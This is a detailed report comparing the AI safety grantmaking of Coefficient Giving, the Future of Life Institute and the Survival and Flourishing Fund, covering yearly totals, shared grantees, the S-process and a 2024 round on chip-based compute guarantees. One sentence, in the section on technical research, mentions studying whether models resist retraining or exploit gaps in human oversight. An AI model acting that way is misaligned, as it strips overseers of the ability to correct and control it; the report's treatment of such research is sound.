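Coefficient Giving, which used the name Open Philanthropy until November 2025, committed $351 million to AI safety work in 2025. FLI recorded $26.7 million in grants across all subjects that year. Both funders think transformative AI may be only a few years away, but FLI moved towards advocacy and public engagement after 2023, while Coefficient Giving more than tripled its funding for technical research in a single year.

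### Donors, staff and published records

Coefficient Giving began as a partnership between the charity evaluator GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and her husband, Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. It became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017). Tuna and Moskovitz intend to give away most of their wealth in their lifetimes, and had given over $4 billion with its help by the time it announced its new name (Coefficient Giving, 2025). The change was meant to attract other donors. Other donors provided over $200 million of the more than $1 billion it directed in 2025 (Coefficient Giving, *2025 Letter from the CEO*, 2026). Most of the total went to causes other than AI, such as global health and farm animal welfare.

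Coefficient Giving chooses causes by how many individuals they affect and how deeply, how little money they already attract, and how much a donor could achieve. Within each cause, programme officers find and investigate potential grantees, then recommend grants. For some causes they can estimate the good done per dollar, but nobody can measure a small fall in the risk of catastrophe, so for AI they rely more on ranking proposals against each other. FLI gives outside reviewers a larger role, at least in its calls for proposals.

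Coefficient Giving has recently made its process much faster. A typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides its main investigator, according to Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. It approved $10 million for the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman 12 days after the first conversation. He is setting up an institute to draw top mathematicians into AI safety. Coefficient Giving says its main constraint is staff time, not money.

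Coefficient Giving's public record of its grants has become less complete. In its early years, the organisation published notes from nearly every conversation with an expert. *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025) says this practice "didn't scale well". The central grants database generally left out money from donors other than Good Ventures. In *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* (2025), chief executive Alexander Berger therefore called it an increasingly inaccurate picture of the organisation's work. Since the change of name, each fund has had its own page of featured grants instead. Anyone who wants a yearly total has to rely mostly on figures that Coefficient Giving chooses to announce.

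### AI giving by year

The FLI column counts grants to outsiders in FLI's own accounts and leaves out transfers to related organisations. A dash marks an unconfirmed amount.

| Year | Coefficient Giving, AI safety | FLI, grants to outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | – | $3.5 million, plus $10 million to a donor-advised fund |
| 2022 | – | $4.2 million, plus $180.9 million with no named recipient |
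| 2023 | about $46 million (unofficial) | at most $2.7 million |
| 2024 | $168 million | $7.1 million |
| 2025 | $351 million | up to $26.7 million |
| 2026 | over $1 billion (expected) | – |

No reliable total exists for 2021 or 2022, though some large grants are known, including $42 million in 2021 for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). The 2023 figure of $46 million comes from Longterm Wiki, an unofficial reference site, and is doubtful. Coefficient Giving gave exactly the same amount to technical research alone in 2024, so one of the figures may be assigned to the wrong year.

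The totals for 2024 and 2025 are Coefficient Giving's own and cover technical safety, security and "fieldbuilding", which means training people and supporting the organisations they work in. Policy work isn't named, so the totals may exclude some or all of it. That might explain why the *AI safety funder bulletin*, a guide for people seeking grants, gives a higher figure for 2025. It counts about $400 million in 226 public grants, an average of $1.8 million.

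A few very large grants pull up the average, so it is a poor guide to the typical grant. Coefficient Giving's technical team made more than 200 grants in 2025 for $157 million, or less than $785,000 on average. The public list is also probably incomplete, because if it included all of those grants, at most 25 others would have to account for the remaining $243 million. For earlier years, only a running total is available. Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced AI* put it at more than 310 grants and $450 million by the spring of 2025, or about $1.5 million per grant.

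On these figures, Coefficient Giving gave about 24 times as much as FLI in 2024 and 13 times as much in 2025. The 2024 ratio overstates the gap because FLI's accounts leave out Lightcone's direct grants. Even if Lightcone paid out all $18.8 million of its outside grants in 2024, Coefficient Giving gave more than six times as much as the two combined.

The gap between the two funders is growing again. Coefficient Giving committed $352 million in August 2026, slightly more than in the whole of 2025, although Berger had warned in March that AI giving might not rise dramatically that year. One recent grant, $160 million for a new alignment research organisation, Resolution, is more than three times the total in FLI's accounts for grants to named outside recipients over five years.

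FLI is still a fairly large funder for its field. With $26.7 million it would rank fifth in the bulletin's table for 2025, just behind the Swiss nonprofit Macroscopic. It isn't in the table, probably because it accepts applications only when it has a call open. Coefficient Giving accounts for over 70% of the money in the table, so every other funder is much smaller.

### Why the $665.8 million is the wrong number to compare

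FLI was a far smaller funder of AI safety than Open Philanthropy, which gave away $450 million over about a decade. FLI received more than that in 2021, when it was given $665.8 million, but it lost much of this money in the markets or moved it to Lightcone.

Buterin's gift to FLI is more comparable to a donor's fortune than to a year's grants. Moskovitz was worth nearly $19 billion in 2023, about 28 times the gift's stated value, although he and Tuna divide their giving among many more causes than FLI does.

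### What each funder pays for

Technical research rose from 27% of Coefficient Giving's AI safety funding in 2024 to 45% in 2025, if its two announcements define the work in the same way. Berger attributes the increase to more capable models, which let researchers test predictions that used to be theoretical, such as whether a model will resist retraining or exploit gaps in human oversight. Research was then limited by a shortage of money and people, and no longer by a lack of useful things to study.

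FLI's technical awards in 2025 totaled between $1.9 million and $2.7 million, so Coefficient Giving spent roughly 60 to 80 times as much on technical work. This gap is a good argument for FLI's change of direction. Another $2 million from FLI would have added about 1% to what technical researchers received from Coefficient Giving alone, while the same sum could have a larger effect in a field that few others fund.

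The argument was weaker in 2024. Berger now thinks Open Philanthropy spent too slowly on technical research that year, because it struggled to hire senior staff and past grants had disappointed it. In the same year, no technical safety group appeared on FLI's list of invited grants. FLI could not have known that Open Philanthropy would regret its caution, but researchers had fewer places to seek funding just when FLI stepped back.

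In governance, Open Philanthropy opened its first call for proposals in 2024. Open Philanthropy's *Request for proposals* lists six areas:

- technical tools for governance, such as tracking computing power or securing a model's weights
- government policies, in enough detail for officials to carry them out
- rules that AI companies could adopt or be required to follow
- international agreements
- law, including liability and antitrust
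- analysis of how AI might develop and what could go wrong

The call excludes work without major relevance to a global catastrophe. FLI's grants for voice actors and for work on AI in maternal health care would almost certainly be ineligible.

The two funders also prefer different grant sizes. Open Philanthropy usually wants to start new grantees at $200,000 to $2 million a year and would rather leave smaller projects to others. FLI's larger calls usually cap grants at $500,000 over up to three years, which is about $167,000 a year if spread over all three. Many of FLI's grantees would therefore be too small for Open Philanthropy even if it liked their subject.

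Coefficient Giving funds short training programmes that take many people. In 2019 it gave $250,000 to a summer programme for software engineers that became MATS, which pairs new researchers with experienced mentors. The first MATS group had five fellows, and the programme now takes around 100 at a time. MATS reports that over 80% of its former participants work full-time in AI safety and security. Berger discloses that his wife works at MATS. FLI has chosen 26 fellows since 2021 and pays most of them for five years of a PhD. FLI's longer fellowships give students more freedom, but MATS can respond much sooner when the field changes.

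Berger counts it as a success that former MATS participants make up a meaningful part of the safety staff at some of the biggest AI companies. FLI asks its technical fellows to give away half their pay if they take such a job within two years. These positions reflect a factual disagreement about whether safety staff make the companies' products safer or mainly help the companies move faster, and neither funder has published evidence that would settle it.

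### Shared grantees

The table lists well-documented grants from each funder but may not include all of them. The first row is based on *More Concern From Silicon Valley Donors About the Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, and the amount for FAR AI comes from Longterm Wiki (2026).

| Grantee | Coefficient Giving | FLI |
|---|---|---|
| CHAI, Berkeley | $5.5 million to launch it (2016) | $846,000 (2023 and 2024) |
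| Center for AI Safety | $5.2 million (2022) | $22,000 (2023) and a later award, amount unconfirmed |
| FAR AI | $28.7 million over three years (2025) | $1.86 million (2023) |
| Redwood Research | over $70 million for two years (2026) | $500,000 (2023) |
| Longview Philanthropy | early general support, amount unconfirmed | $100,000 (2024) |
| Nuclear winter research by Robock and Toon | nearly $6 million (2017 and 2020) | $500,000 to Robock and an unconfirmed amount to Toon (2023) |

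Both funders thus supported work on nuclear war, and Open Philanthropy gave more for it. They also overlap in principle on journalism and public awareness, which Berger and Oehlsen, in *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*, name among the kinds of work they value, though they don't say how much of either they have funded. Berger and Oehlsen also list authoritarian control through surveillance and personalised propaganda among the worst risks from AI, a risk close to the first of FLI's three scenarios for concentrated power. Their list does not include FLI's fear that a few companies could become more powerful than elected governments.

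The two funders differ most clearly in whom they try to organise. FLI has funded churches, trade unions and protest groups, none of which appear among the priorities that Berger and Oehlsen set out. Coefficient Giving gave $65 million to biosecurity in 2025 and more than $150 million so far this year, while FLI has run no funding call on the subject. Coefficient Giving also funds tests of what AI agents can do, on which it spent roughly $25 million in 2024 as Open Philanthropy.

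### Two theories of what lawmakers need

Both funders believe that companies competing to build AI will spend too little on safety. Coefficient Giving describes this as a market failure, because a company keeps the profits from a more capable model while everyone shares the risk. It wants governments to act on the largest dangers and is usually sceptical of rules aimed at smaller harms.

Coefficient Giving's policy grants mostly supply expertise. They fund researchers to work out proposals in detail, think tanks to employ them, and fellowships that bring people who understand AI into government. FLI thinks many lawmakers already understand the danger but doubt that their voters care, so its call for organised groups funds pressure on them. A senator who wants to regulate AI but has nobody to draft the bill needs Coefficient Giving's kind of help, while one who has a drafted bill but no reason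 to risk a fight with the industry needs FLI's.

The aims also differ. Berger and Oehlsen expect AI to be mostly beneficial and want democracies to stay ahead of authoritarian countries. FLI wants to prohibit superintelligence, at least for now, and has funded a project to make an international moratorium on scaling up AI seem normal. These goals could conflict, because a country can't easily join a moratorium while trying to stay ahead.

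They also drew different lessons from the veto of California's AI safety bill, SB 1047. Berger thinks the bill's original version helped mobilise some thoughtful and influential opponents, and he wonders whether safety advocates made avoidable mistakes that added to the backlash. He doesn't mention FLI. His worry is close to Buterin's and may be one reason Coefficient Giving insists on keeping AI safety bipartisan. FLI has sought wider support differently, by funding religious and conservative groups along with unions.

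Berger called progress on policy in 2024 "disappointing" and found technical research "increasingly fruitful". But Coefficient Giving still works on AI policy, and it recently hired Caleb Watney to lead that work in Washington.

### Criticism in Washington

In October 2023 Politico published *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, an investigation of Open Philanthropy. It centred on the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that places technology fellows in government and pays their salaries, which US law allows. Open Philanthropy set aside nearly $3 million in 2022 for the first group of fellows. When the article appeared, Horizon fellows worked for four senators involved in AI legislation, among others, and current or former fellows worked at the departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State.

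Open Philanthropy also paid for much of the outside advice that officials relied on. It had given CSET, the Georgetown think tank, $97 million in two grants. In the spring of 2023 it gave the RAND Corporation $5.5 million for work on AI and $10 million for biosecurity. That April a RAND researcher told allies he had shared a plan for licensing advanced AI with about 40 congressional staff. RAND denied that the grants influenced its recommendations.

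Critics made two main complaints. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared that attention to extinction would crowd out harms that AI already causes, such as bias and misinformation. She and others also thought a licensing system would protect the leading companies, two of which had ties to Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and one of its programme officers sat on the board of Anthropic, in which Moskovitz was an early investor.

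Open Philanthropy's spokesperson, Mike Levine, replied that rules for the most advanced models would burden rich companies and exempt start-ups. He also denied any financial motive, and Moskovitz promised to put any profit from Anthropic back into philanthropy. The promise addresses personal gain but not the whole conflict of interest, because his philanthropy would still have more money if Anthropic did well.

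The evidence about the fellows is mixed. Horizon's director said that it did not select for belief in long-term risks or tell fellows which office to join. But in a 2022 document, Open Philanthropy said the programme would consider people who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, while also welcoming other views. A programme can shape the advice senators hear through the fellows it selects, even if it never instructs them. Still, "took over Washington" was an overstatement, given how little AI safety legislation Congress passed the following year.

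FLI has drawn both complaints too. The charge of serving the largest companies is harder to sustain against FLI, which wants to ban the superintelligence those companies are trying to build. FLI is more often too loud than too secretive. It advertises and gathers signatures in its own name, so lawmakers can usually tell when it is trying to influence them, though they can't always tell when one of its grantees is.

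Critics of the two funders would therefore need to seek different remedies. In Open Philanthropy's case, David Skaggs, a former congressman who chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, wanted full disclosure of where the fellows came from. Disclosure would help less with a public campaign that already carries FLI's name.

### Money between the two funders

Open Philanthropy supported FLI from 2015 until around the time of the 2021 gift. The amounts come from Open Philanthropy's list of grants, except the one in the last row, which comes from its page on that grant.

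| Date | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| August 2015 | $1,186,000 | Projects from FLI's first AI safety call |
| March 2016 | $100,000 | General support |
| May 2017 | $100,000 | General support, mainly to run a call for technical research |
| June 2018 | $250,000 | General support over two years |
| October 2019 | $100,000 | General support |
| Between late 2019 and 2022 | $176,000 | Educational materials on AI risk |

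The six grants total $1,912,000, which matches the $1.9 million listed on the Effective Altruism Forum's page about FLI. The 2017 grant probably helped FLI run its 2018 grant round, whose awards Musk funded.

Open Philanthropy was an important supporter while FLI was small. Excluding the 2015 grant, which went to FLI's own grantees, it gave $726,000, more than FLI spent in all of 2020. Its last confirmed grant to FLI was for educational materials. By then FLI had little need for more, since all six grants together equaled 0.3% of the stated value of Buterin's gift.

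FLI's only known payment in the other direction is a 2022 grant of $161,865 to the Good Ventures Foundation for an AI fellowship programme. The payment was almost certainly for the five PhD fellows whose costs the two funders shared. A combined total of the two funders' AI grants should exclude it, because Good Ventures' figures probably already include the stipends it covered.

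## Comparison with the Survival and Flourishing Fund

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) recommended $34.3 million in grants in 2025, somewhat more than FLI recorded that year. Jaan Tallinn, one of FLI's five directors, was to provide all of it. The two funders support many of the same groups but choose them differently. FLI relies on outside reviewers or its own staff, while SFF has several advisers who each direct part of the budget to whatever they value most.

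### Jaan Tallinn and the other donors

Tallinn helped build the file-sharing program Kazaa and then Skype, and became an early investor in DeepMind and Anthropic. He has helped direct about $150 million through SFF to more than 300 projects, according to Estonian World's *Estonian tech pioneer Jaan Tallinn named to the TIME100 Philanthropy list* (2026).

Other donors have joined some rounds. Jed McCaleb, a cryptocurrency entrepreneur, took part in the first round of 2021, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2021-H1-process recommendations announcement* (2021). The second round that year had three donors. FLI joined a round in 2024, but Tallinn was the only donor in the main rounds of 2024 and 2025.

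Tallinn therefore has influence over two of the larger funders in AI safety. He is also on the board of the Lightcone Foundation, which holds much of what remains of Buterin's gift. These overlapping roles mean the field has fewer independent funders than a list of their names suggests, though they don't obviously benefit him personally. It is unconfirmed how much FLI's directors are involved in individual grants.

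His investments are in tension with FLI's campaigns. Shapira (2026), in *URGENT — Someone Is Funding YOU To Help Lower P(Doom) Right Now!*, calls him one of Anthropic's largest shareholders, and FLI discourages its fellows from joining Anthropic, among other companies. A ban on superintelligence would probably reduce the value of his shares, so any influence the investment has had on FLI hasn't stopped FLI from campaigning against his financial interest.

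Shapira, who assessed applications for SFF in 2026, divides Tallinn's priorities for AI into "restrictive" and "constructive" work. Restrictive work includes certificates for large data centres, speed limits on training, liability laws and a global off switch. Constructive work is meant to make advanced AI go well if it comes anyway, for example through controls built into hardware. FLI's policy work is closer to the restrictive kind.

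SFF has also supported FLI directly, with $500,000 by one count. That money may have come from Tallinn, who co-founded FLI and provides most of SFF's funding, and founders commonly support their own charities.

### How the S-process works

SFF calls its method the S-process, with "S" for simulation. Tallinn developed it with Andrew Critch and Oliver Habryka, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF’s “S-process” for making grant recommendations*. A round takes six to eight months and has five main steps:

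1. An applicant requests a speculation grant, a quick payment from one of about 40 people to whom SFF has given budgets for this purpose. Over 95% of the applications assessed in past rounds had received one, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund.
2. Advisers known as recommenders read the applications. For each applicant, a recommender draws a curve of how much good each further dollar would do. The curve normally falls, because the first $100,000 might keep an organisation open and the fifth might only pay for a minor project.
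3. Software gives each recommender a simulated budget. The recommenders take turns spending, and each puts the next bit of money wherever their own curve is highest, given what every applicant has already received.
4. The donor draws similar curves for the recommenders, showing how much the donor values letting each of them direct another dollar. These curves determine the size of the budgets.
5. The recommenders discuss the results and adjust their curves. The donor can then change the amounts, and has the final say on what to pay.

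Suppose a donor has $200,000 and trusts two recommenders, Ana and Ben, equally, so each has $100,000 to spend. A laboratory and a campaign group have applied. The table shows how much good Ana and Ben think each dollar would do.

| | Laboratory, first $100,000 | Laboratory, second $100,000 | Campaign group, first $100,000 | Campaign group, second $100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10 | 8 | 1 | 0 |
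| Ben | 8 | 5 | 9 | 6 |
| Average | 9 | 6.5 | 5 | 3 |

Ana gives her $100,000 to the laboratory, and Ben gives his to the campaign group. A committee using average scores would have given all $200,000 to the laboratory, because the laboratory's second $100,000 still scores higher (6.5) than the campaign group's first (5).

Now suppose the donor adds another $100,000. Ana would give it to the laboratory, and Ben would give it to the campaign group. Ben values the laboratory's first $100,000 at 8 and the grant to the campaign group at 6, so he would have preferred to fund the laboratory. But Ana has already provided its first $100,000, and he values the second at only 5. Recommenders therefore don't have to guess what the others will fund. The real process uses continuous curves and can take much smaller steps, so it should matter little who goes first.

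A recommender could try to exploit this. Ben, for example, might pretend to think little of the laboratory so that Ana pays for it. Mowshowitz (2026), who has taken part in SFF's process four times, accepts in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* that people can game the S-process to some extent, but thinks other participants would notice.

### What the S-process and FLI's methods favour

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) designed the S-process to favour projects that at least one recommender is excited about over projects that everyone finds acceptable. This helps unusual applicants, including some that other recommenders think SFF shouldn't fund. Its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) marks these disputed grants with asterisks. At least two recommenders publicly objected to a $667,000 grant for the company Ovelle Bio, and one objected to $30,000 for Zig Zag Technology.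 In the same round, SFF added a simulated recommender that averaged everyone's curves, but it accounted for only $3.6 million, about a tenth of the total.

In FLI's peer-reviewed calls, a proposal that one reviewer loves and another thinks worthless would usually lose to one that both consider good. Peer review suits a subject such as nuclear winter, where experts can judge whether a climate model is sound. It suits new kinds of advocacy less well, because there are few agreed standards for judging them. FLI's invited grants can go to unusual projects too, but only if FLI's staff already know about them, whereas anyone eligible can apply to SFF.

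SFF also reveals more about its decisions than FLI does. In 2025, it named nine of its twelve recommenders and published how much each group of them recommended for each applicant. FLI keeps its reviews confidential and doesn't say who supported an invited grant.

With these details, readers can check for some conflicts of interest. Two of the 2025 recommenders, Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, lead the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that now campaigns against superintelligence. MIRI received $1.61 million, the third-largest grant of the round. But the group of recommenders that included Bourgon and Soares accounted for only $46,000 of that, so there is little sign that they steered money to their own employer.

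The main weakness of the S-process is the recommenders' workload. In 2026 they had over 200 applications to consider, even after a first round of filtering, and SFF expected each recommender to spend about 30 hours in total. That allows about nine minutes per application, even without meetings. Mowshowitz spent longer, in some rounds several times as long, and still thought the process was "clearly breaking down". Peer review copes better with large numbers of proposals because a funder can divide them among more reviewers.

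The form of the grants differs as well. Nearly all of SFF's are for general support, while FLI's calls mostly fund specific projects.

### SFF's grants since 2021

The yearly totals below come from the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* and its later announcements.

| Year | Rounds | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $9.8 million and $9.6 million | $19.4 million |
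| 2022 | $8.1 million and $10.0 million | $18.1 million |
| 2023 | $21.0 million and $21.3 million | $42.3 million |
| 2024 | $19.9 million, and $4.1 million for AI hardware | $24.0 million |
| 2025 | $34.9 million | $34.9 million |
| 2026 | main round and three themed rounds | $20–40 million (expected) |

SFF's home page, as copied by Longterm Wiki, lists different totals for some years. Its $33 million for 2023 probably excludes $9.6 million from Lightspeed Grants, a separate programme that Tallinn asked SFF to include in its announcement. Its total for 2024 is $41 million, which is $17 million more than the two rounds. SFF also began making grants on its own initiative that year, without applications, which could explain most of the difference. If so, SFF gave a large part of its money in 2024 in much the same way that FLI makes invited grants.

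The 2025 total is also uncertain because about $9.7 million of it was matching pledges, which SFF's donor pays only if the recipient raises money elsewhere.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) recommended 86% of its 2025 money for AI and 7% for biosecurity, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (JuanGarcia, 2025). JuanGarcia sorted the recipients after a brief look at their websites. In the 2024 main round, AI's share was roughly three-quarters, according to an unofficial tally.

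SFF does not report how much it grants for policy or advocacy. In a rough sorting of the 2025 grants by each recipient's main activity, groups that work on AI policy or law received about $12 million, or a third of the total. The largest of these grants were $1.64 million for the AI Policy Institute and $1.02 million for a policy centre at RAND. The share rises to about half if it includes MIRI, the AI Futures Project, Palisade Research and CivAI, which do much of their work to warn officials or the public about AI. Unlike FLI, SFF funded no churches or trade unions in that round.

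Both funders turned to the problem of concentrated power in the summer of 2024. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) had a "Freedom Track" and a "Fairness Track" in its main round that year, each with its own recommenders. It describes the first as a search for ways to avoid "concentrations of authority" and the second as a way to "empower the disempowered". Applications closed on 15 July, two weeks before FLI began its first review of proposals on power concentration. In 2025, $15.4 million went to applications aimed at one or both tracks, but applicants chose these labels themselves, so much of the money probably paid for work mainly about something else.

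In 2026 SFF added separate rounds on climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement, with $2–4 million for each. FLI, by contrast, has narrowed its calls to AI alone.

### Grantees in common

At least ten of SFF's 2025 grantees have also received money from FLI. SFF recommended $5.3 million for them, 15% of its total for the round. The FLI column includes only known amounts.

| Grantee | SFF, 2025 | FLI, 2021–2025 |
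|---|---|---|
| FAR AI | $919,000 | $1,858,000 |
| Tarbell | $783,000 | $150,000 |
| Oxford China Policy Lab | $719,000 | $252,000 |
| Centre for Long-Term Resilience | $565,000 | $769,000 |
| METR (formerly ARC Evals) | $548,000 | $1,401,000 |
| Encode | $516,000 | $250,000 |
| Center for Humane Technology | $468,000 | $500,000 |
| The Future Society | $336,000 | $485,000 |
| Center for AI Safety | $289,000 | $43,000 |
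| Foresight Institute | $175,000 | $1,537,000 |

SFF also recommended $101,000 for a group at the University of Toronto working on language technology and AI safety. This may be the lab of Zhijing Jin, the former FLI fellow.

A second funder makes these organisations less dependent on the first. SFF encourages them to find other funders through matching pledges, which five of the ten accepted for part of their grants. FAR AI's pledge was worth 25 cents per outside dollar, up to $719,000, so FAR AI had to raise about $2.9 million elsewhere to claim all of it. An FLI grant to such a group could therefore also release money from Tallinn.

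### The 2024 hardware round

In 2024 FLI put $1 million into an SFF round on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or "flexHEGs". These mechanisms, built into the specialised chips used to train large AI models, could check whether the user is following agreed rules and block work that breaks them. They might let rival countries accept limits on AI without trusting each other or opening their data centres to inspectors.

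The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Application Announcement* (2024) describes how such a chip would work. Every instruction would pass through a secure processor before it reached the main one. The secure processor would check the work against the current rules. These rules might limit the size of a training run, require a licence for very large computations, or make developers include standard safety tests in training. The parties to an agreement could later change the rules through a cryptographic process they jointly control.

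Someone could open the chip to get around the rules, so it would need to detect tampering and disable itself. An independent power source would keep this protection working when the chip was unplugged. SFF didn't think the chip had to withstand every attack by a government. Training a leading model then took tens of thousands of chips, so it might be enough to make tampering with each one expensive and likely to fail.

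The checks would run on the chip, and no data would leave it without the owner's permission. SFF argued that this removed the need for a central register of chips. The mechanisms would go only into chips for data centres, not personal computers.

SFF wanted prototypes within 12 months and was willing to pay extra for speed. Recipients normally had to publish their designs for anyone to use. Applicants could also propose to attack the designs or challenge the assumptions behind them, which was useful because the technology's value depends on how hard it is to defeat.

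FLI had already announced its own project on governing AI through chips in February 2024, in comments to the US government on export controls (Chaudhry and Klein 2024, *FLI Response to Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)*). One of the hardware round's four recommenders, Richard Mallah, had also worked on AI safety for FLI.

The third donor was Blake Borgeson, a biotechnology entrepreneur. The amounts come from the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEGs)* (2024).

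| Recipient | Tallinn | FLI | Borgeson | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodo Design | $1,094,000 | – | $135,000 | $1,229,000 |
| Earendil, security layers | $682,000 | – | $96,000 | $778,000 |
| Earendil, standards infrastructure | $547,000 | – | $17,000 | $564,000 |
| University of Southern California | – | $493,000 | $19,000 | $512,000 |
| TamperSec | $376,000 | – | $85,000 | $461,000 |
| Oregon State University | – | $254,000 | $17,000 | $271,000 |
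| Worcester Polytechnic Institute and University of Massachusetts Amherst | – | $209,000 | $24,000 | $233,000 |
| Mila | – | $23,000 | $6,000 | $29,000 |
| Center for AI Safety | – | $21,000 | $1,000 | $22,000 |
| All | $2,699,000 | $1,000,000 | $400,000 | $4,099,000 |

FLI paid only universities and nonprofits, and Tallinn paid only companies. The most likely reason is legal, since a private donor can fund companies more freely than a US charity can. The division is therefore probably weak evidence of which projects FLI liked best.

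SFF lists all nine grants as general support, so it isn't clear what each university planned to build. The grants to Mila and the Center for AI Safety were too small to pay for much hardware and may have funded a study or a design. SFF also warned that some grants might fall through. It is unconfirmed whether any of FLI's five grants led to a working prototype.

The Future of Life Institute's list of 2024 grants does not include the amount it paid. Counting the $1 million would raise the confirmed total for the institute's technical research awards since 2024 from $1.7 million to $2.7 million.

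The technology could address part of Buterin's worry about authoritarian enforcement, because a government wouldn't need to watch everything people run on their chips. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) makes the related argument that current approaches to governing AI struggle to coordinate countries without exposing sensitive information. But a chip that can enforce a wide range of rules can also enforce bad ones. Joint control would stop one country from rewriting the rules alone. It would do much less to protect a small company or an ordinary citizen if all the governments in charge agreed on a rule that harmed them.

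### The three funders

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) lists grantmaking as one of four kinds of work on its home page, and in its report on 2024 it gave most prominence to its "sustained outreach and advocacy", while Coefficient Giving and the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) mainly direct grants. In the table, FLI's amounts are for grants to outside recipients, as recorded in its own accounts. Coefficient Giving's amounts are for AI safety only, and SFF's are for its announced rounds.

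| | FLI | Coefficient Giving | SFF |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $7.1 million | $168 million | $24.0 million |
| 2025 | up to $26.7 million | $351 million | $34.9 million |
| Focus | AI policy, public engagement and some research | AI safety research, policy expertise and training, alongside other causes | Mostly AI, from technical research to advocacy |
| Method | Outside review for calls, staff decisions for invited grants | Staff investigate and recommend grants | Recommenders' value curves, with the donor's final say |
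| Openness to applicants | Only when a call is open | Calls for proposals, and staff also seek out grantees | Applications at any time, usually considered in a yearly round |
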